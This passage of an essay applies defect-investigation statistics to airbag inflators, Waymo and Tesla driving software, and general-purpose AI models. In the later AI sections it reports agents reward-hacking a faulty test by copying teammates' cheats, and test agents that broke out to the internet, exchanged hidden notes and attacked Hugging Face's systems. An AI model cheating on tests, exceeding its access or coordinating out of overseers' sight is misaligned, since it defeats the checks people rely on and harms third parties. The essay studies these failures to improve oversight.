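The seven inflators that burst and the more than a million that deployed safely all had the same kind of weld, so friction welding alone can't explain why only some burst. It could explain why ARC's inflators burst more often than other companies', but testing this requires a comparison with inflators made in other ways.

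### Comparing ARC with other companies

GM had complained that NHTSA's case lacked such a comparison, and the agency added one in 2024. Since 2015 it had required manufacturers to report every suspected rupture. It found 18 potentially relevant reports about front air bag inflators made by companies other than ARC and Takata, but excluded 17 of them. Ten ruptures had happened abroad, six inflators appeared to be substandard or imitation products, and one had scratches apparently from a tool. That left one rupture to compare with ARC's seven.

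NHTSA didn't say how many inflators the other companies had made or how often those inflators had deployed, but the comparison can still be useful. If ARC's inflators were no more likely to rupture than the others and accounted for half of all deployments, there would be about a 3.5% chance of ARC having at least seven of the eight ruptures. If they accounted for a quarter of deployments, the chance would be about 0.04%.

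The comparison has weaknesses. NHTSA chose which reports to exclude after receiving them. The manufacturers of the cars with the other company's inflator recalled whole models after one rupture, so nobody knows whether there would have been more ruptures. NHTSA also assumed that it would have heard of any comparable rupture before 2015. But the complaint about ARC's first rupture, in January 2009, is dated almost six years later, in December 2014. If a driver with permanent nerve damage took that long to complain, the agency could have missed ruptures in other makes.

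Even so, I think the comparison is better evidence of a raised rate than NHTSA's observation that ruptures kept happening outside earlier recalls. Most of those recalls covered between a few dozen and a few thousand vehicles from a single production lot, out of about 49 million. The next rupture would almost certainly have been outside them whether or not the failures shared a cause.

### A narrower recall

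Three of the seven ruptures were in Chevrolet Traverses from the 2015 and 2017 model years. After the third, GM recalled the 2014 to 2017 model years of the Traverse and two related models. NHTSA called the recall insufficient and said there was no evidence that any group of inflators was safer than the rest.

Suppose the recalled models accounted for 2% of all deployments. If every ARC inflator had the same risk, the chance that at least three of the seven ruptures would occur in those models is about one in 3,800. But someone choosing the group after the crashes could have picked any of perhaps 100 others, which raises the chance of finding such a cluster to about 3%. With the same 2% share, the recalled models had about 110 ruptures per million deployments, and the remaining vehicles had about three.

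This would support recalling the GM models first, but it doesn't show that the others are safe, since they had four ruptures. The 2% is also my assumption, so this is only an illustration. Data on actual deployments by model and factory would show whether the cluster is real. NHTSA required the manufacturers to provide evidence for narrowing the recall, citing a remark in Pitman Arms that there is "justice" in making them collect data on their cars' failures. This is reasonable because they have much of the production data, but with only seven ruptures, failing to find a safer group doesn't show that the risk is uniform.

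### What a recall could prevent

Suppose 30 million of the affected vehicles are still in use and replacing their inflators costs $100 per vehicle. If every owner took part, the recall would cost $3 billion and prevent about three ruptures, or $1 billion per rupture prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $14 million in its economic analyses, and most ruptures haven't been fatal. The $100 figure is invented, but even if every rupture killed someone, the repair would have to cost about $1.40 per vehicle for the recall to break even.

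Repairs also have risks. If mechanics left one replacement air bag in 10,000 unable to deploy, about 110 would fail in the 1.1 million future deployments, far more than the three expected ruptures. Better quality control could reduce that number, but with ruptures this rare, even a small repair error rate matters.

NHTSA rejected this kind of reasoning. It argued that Wheels weighed safety against cost for parts that wear out, while an air bag inflator should last until it is used and never burst. It also wrote that the Safety Act doesn't allow an unreasonable risk to go unaddressed just because a recall would be expensive or hard to organise.

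This strict approach has some merit. A company that knows it must repair a dangerous manufacturing fault, whatever the cost, has more reason to inspect its products before selling them. Forecasts can also be wrong, and drivers never agreed to the risk. But if cost is irrelevant and a negligible number of injuries is enough, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the agency can establish a defect across the whole group, and NHTSA itself was not yet convinced that there was one.

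### The retreat of December 2024

In August 2024 NHTSA wrote that more analysis was unlikely to clarify the unsettled issues much. On December 18 it decided that "further investigation is warranted". Claims Journal reports that the agency changed its position after reviewing comments about manufacturing differences between plants. Krisher (2024) calls the move vastly different from the agency's position in July, when it reaffirmed its view that the inflators were dangerous.

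NHTSA now wanted more information about differences in the inflators' engineering and in how the factories made them, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA to Extend Airbag Probe Rather Than Require Vehicle Recall* (2024). It had dismissed much the same differences in August for lack of evidence that they affected the risk. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall* quotes the agency's plan to send new requests for information and, if appropriate, take more comments before considering a final decision.

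The decision left the investigation open after more than nine years, without ordering a recall or clearing the inflators. It was defensible if the new data could separate riskier inflators from safer ones. The agency would have learned little by just waiting for more ruptures, because at a rate of three ruptures every 33 years, the chance of seeing none in the next five years is about 63%.

### Twelve ruptures and no denominator

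NHTSA left six imitation or substandard inflators out of its ARC comparison, and some of them probably belonged to its next case. By July 2024 the agency knew of five ruptures in Chevrolet Malibus with substandard replacement air bags, but it had identified the manufacturer in only one. Photographs and fragments later connected the other four to Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, or DTN.

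NHTSA's *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Manufactured by Jilin* (2026), issued in April, covers inflators whose markings begin with DTN60DB. Twelve ruptured between May 2023 and February 2026, nine in Malibus and three in Hyundai Sonatas, killing ten drivers and severely injuring the other two. At least ten of the cars had received the inflators as replacements after an earlier crash. Unknown importers brought the inflators into the country, probably illegally, and the agency could not estimate how many inflators there were.

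| | ARC | DTN60DB |
|---|---|---|
| US ruptures | 7 | 12 |
| Deaths | 1 | 10 |
| Time from first to last rupture | 14 years | Under 3 years |
| Inflators | About 51 million | Unknown |
| Deployments | About 1.35 million, estimated | Unknown |

Without a denominator, nobody can calculate the DTN inflators' failure rate, but we can ask how large the denominator would have to be for the failures to be unremarkable. About 2.6% of ARC's inflators have deployed. If they were in service for about 12 years on average, roughly 0.2% deployed each year, or 0.6% over three years. Applying these rates to the DTN inflators gives the following.

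| DTN inflators installed | Expected deployments in three years | Ruptures per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 5 |
| 100,000 | 600 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 million | 6,000 | 1 in 500 |

Even the last rate is nearly 400 times the revised ARC estimate. Matching ARC's rate would take about 2.3 million deployments and, on these assumptions, 386 million inflators, more than the number of cars in the United States. Drivers whose cars have been in one crash may be more likely to have another, but doubling or tripling the deployment rate would not change the conclusion. NHTSA could act without knowing the exposure because no plausible exposure would make twelve ruptures normal.

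Almost all of the inflator failures counted are in excess of the base rate. The calculation would be less convincing for a failure with a substantial base rate, such as suicide among chatbot users.

### The inflators that worked

Nobody has a reason to look up who made an inflator that deploys safely. Investigators usually examine the part after a driver has suffered an unusual wound or metal has flown through the car. Thousands of DTN inflators could have worked without anyone checking who made them, so the twelve known ruptures don't mean that every DTN inflator bursts.

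Milder ruptures may also go unnoticed. Ten of the twelve known DTN ruptures were fatal, compared with one of ARC's seven in the United States. DTN's inflators may burst more violently, but people are also less likely to trace an illegally imported part when a rupture only bruises the driver. If so, there have been more than twelve ruptures, and the share that were fatal is lower than ten in twelve. Carmakers must report suspected ruptures to NHTSA, but a repair shop that fitted an illegal inflator has a strong reason not to tell anyone.

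Unreported safe deployments could mislead an investigator who compared the share of examined inflators that had burst. They don't affect the argument from the largest plausible exposure, because it already allows for any number of safe deployments up to that limit. Any unreported ruptures would strengthen the case against the inflators.

### The cost of acting

The DTN case was also easier because acting on it cost much less. A final decision that the inflators are defective would make it illegal to sell them for installation in a car in the United States. Honest repair shops would lose little, since they can use other parts. NHTSA skipped its usual letter asking for a recall, held no public hearing and allowed 15 days for comments.

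A sales ban could come too late for people who already have one of these inflators. Carmakers know which vehicles left the factory with ARC's inflators, but nobody has a list of the cars with DTN's. A mechanic could identify a DTN inflator by a barcode label that, according to NHTSA, remains visible when the inflator is installed in an air bag module. But someone who bought a used Malibu might not know it had been in a crash, and so might have no reason to ask for a check. NHTSA received its first complaint about a DTN inflator in June 2023 and opened its investigation in October 2025. Seven of the twelve ruptures happened after July 2024, and all seven were fatal.

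## Investigating fleets that run the same software

In April 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 robotaxis after an incident on a flooded road. On faster roads, the cars might slow down for deep water instead of stopping. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, every affected car had received an interim software update by April 20, four days before the recall began. Waymo could act on a single incident because its cars run the same software. By contrast, NHTSA spent more than nine years investigating ARC's airbag inflators without settling whether seven ruptures revealed a fault in all 51 million of them.

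### One failure, every copy

A factory can make a good inflator and a bad one on the same day, so one rupture is weak evidence about the next inflator off the line. Copies of a program don't vary like that. If engineers can reproduce a failure from a car's recorded sensor data, any other car with the same software should make the same mistake in the same situation. The share of defective copies is then 100%, and the uncertain part is how often the situation arises:

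$$\text{failures} = \text{encounters} \times \text{share with the trigger} \times \text{chance of failure given the trigger}.$$

Suppose each of 3,000 robotaxis encounters two stopped school buses per school day, and the software always fails under a condition present in one encounter in 5,000. The fleet will average 1.2 failures per school day, but any one car will fail about once in 2,500 school days, or roughly 14 school years. Each failure would therefore look like a one-off, as with the Pentium's division errors.

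The argument holds only to the extent that the copies are the same. A new release can take days to reach every car, so a fleet often runs two versions at once. A dirty or misaligned camera or an out-of-date map gives the program different input. Some triggers exist only in certain places, such as an unusual set of traffic lights. In the flooded-road recall, Waymo identified the cars to recall by the software each one had and whether it could drive without a person (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

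### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no one in the driver's seat went around a school bus in Atlanta. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car first stopped for the bus, then drove across its front and down its side, near students who were getting off.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of a news report about a single incident, in which a Waymo vehicle drove around a stopped school bus. The agency argued in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents were likely to have happened before, because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. The inference is sensible for a fleet of identical drivers, but it assumes that the software had stayed the same for all those miles.

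Waymo later reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the fault appeared with a release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. By the day of the Atlanta incident, the cars had probably driven only a few million miles with that release.

The fault came from two features that worked badly together. Waymo's software was already designed to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

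After the news from Atlanta, the school district in Austin, Texas, checked its own bus camera footage. The counts that followed covered different things.

| Date of count | Number | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 17, 2025 | 1 | The news report from Atlanta |
| November 20, 2025 | 19 | Violations documented by the Austin district |
| December 10, 2025 | 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the software fault |
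| January 2026 | 23 | Violations documented by the Austin district |
| November 2026 | Confidential | Incidents known to NHTSA |

Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, bringing the total that the two cities had documented by November to 25. Waymo's 12 citations account for about half of these. The others may not have led to a citation that Waymo knew about, but some may have had another cause. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the district had videos of 20 illegal passes going back to the first week of classes in August. If any passes did happen that early, the release that spread through the fleet in mid-September is unlikely to have caused them.

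A record from the Oregon Legislature puts the Austin district's total at a little over 7,000 illegal school bus passes by all drivers. If that is a yearly figure, Waymo's 20 made up about 0.7% of the passes between August and early December. Waymo's cars did worse than other drivers if they made up less than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and better if they made up more. The comparison is unusually fair because the same cameras film everyone. But it measures only the size of the risk, and a fault shared by every car is systematic even if human drivers are worse.

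NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would supply the missing exposure data. It also asked which software version each vehicle was running at the time of each incident, whether the system treated buses differently in different places, and what role remote staff had played.

### Violations after the fix

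On October 30, Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. On November 5 it assured the Austin district that updates were in place. By November 20 the district had recorded five more violations, and its lawyer wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

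The five violations were good evidence that the repair was slow, but weaker evidence that it didn't work. Waymo installed it gradually between November 5 and 17, so some of the cars may still have had the old software. The last citation Waymo linked to the fault dates from November 14, before the installation was finished. An investigator would need to check which software version each car was running at the time of its violation.

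On November 24, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 5 to stop them from illegally passing school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told NPR that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo said that no collisions had resulted from the violations. But it refused to suspend service at school times because it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

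That belief made a prediction. If the August release had caused all the violations, they should have stopped once every car had the correction. Suppose an investigator starts out 80% confident in this explanation. If it is right, there is a 2% chance of another violation in the next two months, perhaps because one car missed the update. If there are other causes, the chance is 90%. After one more violation, the probability that the explanation is complete becomes

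$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.02}{0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.90} \approx 0.08.$$

Two months without a violation would instead have raised the estimate to about 98%. These inputs are invented, but a recurrence will usually change the estimate much more than a period without violations, provided the car had the repair.

On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

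Nothing in this account suggests that the car had again calculated that it was blocking the bus. The old fault may well have been gone, while a second cause of the same violation remained. That cause may be systematic too. If remote staff often misread such scenes, or if the software lets one wrong answer from them override what its cameras show, any car in the fleet could repeat the mistake, and a repair to the prediction software would not prevent it.

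More violations followed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one on March 25. In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

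This shows that the repair didn't stop the violations, but the rate may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If there were 16 incidents in those two months and 24 in the six school months that followed, 60% of the incidents would have come after the repair, yet the monthly number would have halved. Only the confidential totals, with dates and numbers of encounters, can show whether the rate fell.

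Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that it could not check the claim. If true, the claim is fairly strong evidence that later changes helped. Austin's count rose by about two a month between late November and late January. At that pace, there should have been about nine more in the four or five months of school between March and early November. But an illegal pass doesn't always lead to a citation, and Waymo itself says the first known case of the fault led to none.

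Waymo has since had a similar experience on freeways. In spring 2026 it restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA (2026), Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November because they could enter closed freeway lanes. The earlier repair may have been incomplete, or a different fault may have had the same result.

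The freeway restriction protected people while engineers looked for the cause, though driving elsewhere can't show whether the freeway software works. Waymo chose not to restrict its cars in the same way around Austin's schools. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Because one company controls the whole fleet, it can reduce the exposure within hours, before anyone has established the cause.

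### What companies must report about crashes

None of the school bus violations that Waymo linked to its software fault caused a collision, so NHTSA's Standing General Order, the main federal reporting rule for automated driving, didn't cover them. The order, first issued in 2021, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set limits, or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

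According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies must also report less serious crashes.

NHTSA amended the order on April 24, 2025, and the changes took effect on June 16. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the new version as significantly easier on companies in some respects. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing. A fall in driver-assistance reports after June 2025 could therefore result from the rule change alone.

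The order is useful for finding individual crashes to investigate, but its crash totals can't be used to rank companies by safety. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, sometimes with different details. The totals also don't account for miles driven, and companies differ in how much they know about their vehicles' crashes. A robotaxi operator can find nearly every collision, however minor, in its sensor records, while a carmaker may not hear about a crash in a customer's car unless the car transmits data or someone complains.

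### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The crash reports were more useful in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system. The agency opened that investigation ten days before the Waymo one, based on very different evidence.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at opening | About 2,000 | About 2.88 million |
| Reports at opening | 1 news report | 58, of which 44 were complaints to NHTSA |
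| Crashes | 0 | 14 |
| Injuries | 0 | 23 |
| Who must watch the road | The software | The driver |

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main kinds of violation. In 18 complaints, six crash reports and one news story, a Tesla allegedly drove through a red light or otherwise failed to respond properly to one. Some of the cars stopped, then moved off while the light was still red. Another 18 complaints, two crash reports and two news stories concerned cars that entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. A smaller group described cars that went straight from a turning lane, or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some complaints described more than one violation.

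All these cars ran some version of FSD, but the violations may have different causes. Failing to recognise a red light and failing to read lane markings, for example, could be separate faults that need separate repairs. The investigation also covers every Tesla that has had the supervised or beta version, so the cars differ in their software and equipment far more than Waymo's do.

Drivers also affect the count. If FSD starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, there may be no violation and no report, so the 58 reports could be a small fraction of the software's mistakes. They could also include some in which the driver was wrong about whether FSD was on. NHTSA is concentrating on whether drivers had enough warning and time to step in, because they can't correct a sudden lane change that is already over.

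The most informative reports described several cars running a red light at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After talking to the state's police and transport authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. Suppose the United States has 300,000 intersections with traffic lights, all equally likely to appear in a report. The chance that any two of 25 unrelated red-light reports would name the same one is about 0.1%. Busy intersections and places with many Teslas would raise that figure, and an investigator must first check that the reports don't describe the same crash. Even so, a repeated location lets engineers test for the problem by driving there with the same software, then trying other intersections with similar lights.

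NHTSA understood that Tesla had already acted to fix the problem in Joppa. If the company corrected only the data for that intersection, an end to violations there would be little evidence of improvement in the rest of the country. If it changed how FSD recognises traffic lights, violations should also become rarer at similar intersections elsewhere.

Tesla did not immediately comment on the investigation but updated the software that week, according to a Xinhua report carried by 新浪汽车, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The company's general position is that FSD requires a fully attentive driver at all times. On December 3, 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for data, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In September 2026, an overview on the Chinese news site 新浪网, *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), still described the cars as under investigation.

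## A procedure for general-purpose models

Investigators of Waymo's robotaxis knew what a car should do at a stopped school bus, and they could ask how many stopped buses the cars had encountered. A general-purpose model has no fixed job. It may check a contract for one user and reorganise a folder of photographs for the next, and its developer may replace it before anyone finishes an investigation. The methods from car and device regulation still help, but developers have to find substitutes for several things those methods rely on.

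### What the older methods assume

A tire that came apart has clearly failed, but whether an AI agent failed by deleting a file depends on what a sensible assistant would have done, since the user may have asked it to tidy the folder. A case definition for a model therefore has to include the right behaviour. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for hospitals to review AI errors one at a time, and its report form has a field for the "expected safe output" as well as the actual one. A manufacturer whose product has a fixed use can also state in advance how often each problem should occur, which nobody can do for a use that customers invent after release.

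The older methods also need a version that stays the same long enough to collect data. A model's failure rate depends on the software around it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Otto (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that the company later found the tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. Versions also change quickly. The CUSUM chart described earlier took about five months to detect a rise from two failures a month to four, and a product with a new version every six weeks would have changed three times by then. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that a hospital may not know when the supplier has altered a model it uses.

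Car failures can be counted per mile and air bag failures per deployment, but a session with a model may be a single question or a day of unsupervised work with thousands of actions. If a new version is used for jobs with twice as many actions, failures per session can double while failures per action stay the same. The best unit depends on the failure. For deleted files, it might be a session in which the model could delete files, or a deletion command it ran.

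A comparable product is hard to find too. A rival company's model attracts different users, and it may have the same fault. Many language models are trained on overlapping text with similar methods, so Kellogg and colleagues treat a weakness in one as a reason to check the others. However, a developer can randomly assign users to the old and new versions during the same weeks, which a carmaker can't do.

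### Failures that spread between agents

The Poisson assumption that failures are independent is already doubtful for identical copies of a model, and agents that work together can also learn mistakes from one another.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Over 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work. The table gives results from several of the experiments.

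| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Some agents also cheated with no example to copy. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that statement, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated before they had any teammates' work to see.

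In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose and 64 always submitted honest work, which left 191 free to choose. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of these 191 that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30%, or about 57 agents per network, three rounds later. A developer who counted these as 57 separate failures would greatly overstate the evidence against the model version, because most probably trace back to the one planted cheat.

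In the simple case where every original failure leads to $m$ failures in total, the variance of the count is $m$ times its mean, rather than equal to the mean as in a Poisson distribution. With $m = 4$, the standard deviation is twice the Poisson value, and an ordinary month can look alarming. Developers can guard against this by recording which agents shared files or messages, then counting each connected group of failures once as well as counting every failure. They should also restore the shared files when they try to reproduce a failure, since an agent rerun alone may not fail.

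How often this happens in real products is unclear. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The agents in the networks all followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But behavior has also spread between agents outside such experiments. Two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service, and later agents found the notes and added their own.

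### Monitoring by capability

Since nobody can list every task in advance, Kellogg and colleagues suggest that hospitals group tasks by the ability they rely on, such as summarising or translating, and monitor each group as a whole. In their illustration, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely to stand out. When staff pool the results from all three tasks, they discover that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length.

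Counting the three tasks together makes an increase easier to detect. Suppose each task normally has two omissions a month and now has four. At the normal rate, any one task has a 14% chance of four or more omissions in a month, which is unremarkable, but the three together have only a 2% chance of 12 or more.

Pooling results across tasks can reveal a fault, but it can also hide one that affects only a single task. If ten tasks normally have two failures each and a fault raises one of them to six, a count that high on that task would occur by chance 1.7% of the time. The pooled count rises from 20 to 24, and a total that high would occur by chance 21% of the time. A developer therefore needs to monitor single tasks as well as groups, which requires more tests and produces more false alarms.

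Capabilities are also hard to define. One request may need several, and Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities or agreed thresholds for errors. Their example is hypothetical, so there is no field evidence yet that grouping by capability finds faults sooner. It also may not help with a fault that depends on a setting, because the setting may affect summaries, translations and file management alike.

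### Incident counts as disease surveillance

Public-health agencies have long worked with late and incomplete reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) adopt the agencies' practice of sorting outbreaks into phases. They propose six phases for each type of AI incident, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", each with its own policy responses. They correct incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention before assigning a phase.

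The researchers used self-driving cars to test whether press reports track real risk, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing. The correlation between these official reports and the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the press, was only 0.12. When the researchers used each source separately to assign a phase to each month, the phases agreed 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance.

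Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. Using only the database, they identified Waymo's arrival in California, its rival Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew this history, and they accept that such events mark changes in the number of cars on the road more than changes in their safety.

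The experts' discretion matters in their other example, deepfakes. The researchers had no count of uses, so they estimated exposure from how many people had bookmarked eight software projects. Under their rules, the latest period was "endemic and mitigated", but they called it "unmitigated" because no outside intervention had clearly reduced the risk. That may be the better description, but the two labels call for different policies, and another panel could have chosen differently.

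The phases may be a good way to tell the public how worried to be about a type of harm. For a developer trying to find out whether an update deletes files, the proposal's requirement for a denominator is more useful. Unlike most outsiders, developers usually have one in their logs.

### What developers must report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds California, New York and Illinois. The table compares three of these jurisdictions' laws, using definitions that Sidhu and colleagues collected. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

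| Law | What a developer must report | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A failure that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Since August 2, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception by a model, outside a test meant to provoke it, that materially raises catastrophic risk | Since January 1, 2026 |
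| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California | From January 1, 2027 |

The EU duty covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, states that it was written with 5 to 15 companies in mind. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. These range from two to 15 days depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity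 breach.

In California, a developer has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a "catastrophic risk" must threaten about fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. New York's law originally had its own thresholds, but legislators replaced them with California's definition, so New York's law will also miss anything that California's misses.

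### Minor failures under these laws

Suppose a fault deletes files for 180 people in a month, and one deletion in 5,000 destroys something valuable enough to count as serious harm to property. The chance of at least one reportable incident under the EU rule that month is about 3.5%. A report becomes more likely than not only after nearly 3,500 deletions, and even then the AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives these reports, might learn of only one of them. Under California's definition, separate deletions would qualify only if together they caused a catastrophe.

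The Hugging Face attack is a real example. Otto traces the behaviour behind it to May 8, 2026, when an agent without internet access tried to get around an impossible task. Within days, agents were exchanging notes. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and OpenAI staff noticed and blocked them. In late June a monitoring tool flagged another intrusion, this time into an internal service, but the company let the run continue until the service failed on July 4. OpenAI restarted its tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that month. None of the earlier events seems serious enough to have required a report in California. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, even the attack fell below SB 53's threshold.

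The EU's law did better, because the attack was reportable there and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Herbosch warns that future incidents of this kind may not be reportable. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But a lower threshold for single events would still miss a pattern of small ones. OpenAI's own staff had seen several of the warning signs, and a regulator who received them might not have done better unless someone connected them.

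The EU code partly addresses this. Companies that sign must record relevant information before a serious incident happens because, according to the code, the information leading up to one is often scattered and may be lost by the time anyone notices it. They must also watch news reports and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. These measures could help a developer notice a pattern, but they don't oblige the developer to tell the authorities about it. The Act has no reporting duty for ordinary incidents, according to the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on the rules for high-risk AI systems.

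European law requires medical device makers to report significant increases in minor incidents, but none of the three laws has an equivalent duty. Adding one would fill the gap but produce more false signals. A lighter option is to report quarterly totals for each type of failure and model version, as carmakers do. These totals are only as good as the codes used to classify the failures, as the GM ignition switch case shows. Sidhu and colleagues also note that AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, which other dangerous industries treat as a normal source of warnings.

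Secrecy makes the problem worse in California. The public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and the versions that legislators receive may leave out trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The Wisconsin trooper was able to link the GM crashes because NHTSA published its complaints. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, but it will contain little if few events meet the definition. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) sees the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and wants California to ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. That is sensible, but evidence about serious incidents alone will show failures mostly after they have done great harm.

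### Exposure data regulators can get

Even a regulator with every report would still need to know how often people used the model. None of these laws requires routine usage figures for each version, like those NHTSA gets for cars. The EU is best placed to ask for them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from developers and access to their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. American states can use ordinary legal powers, as Alabama's attorney general did in subpoenaing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

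A useful request would resemble NHTSA's letter to Waymo. The regulator would ask for the weekly number of sessions with each version, how many involved the suspected condition, and how often the model took the relevant action, such as deleting a file. These are totals, so the developer can supply them without handing over anyone's conversations. The regulator should also ask for complaints as well as automatic alerts. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38% of the incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest.

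A developer cannot measure all of a model's exposure. When another company builds a product on the model, the developer sees the requests but may not know what the product did with the answers. If people can download the model and run it themselves, nobody knows how often they use it.

### Eighteen reports of deleted files

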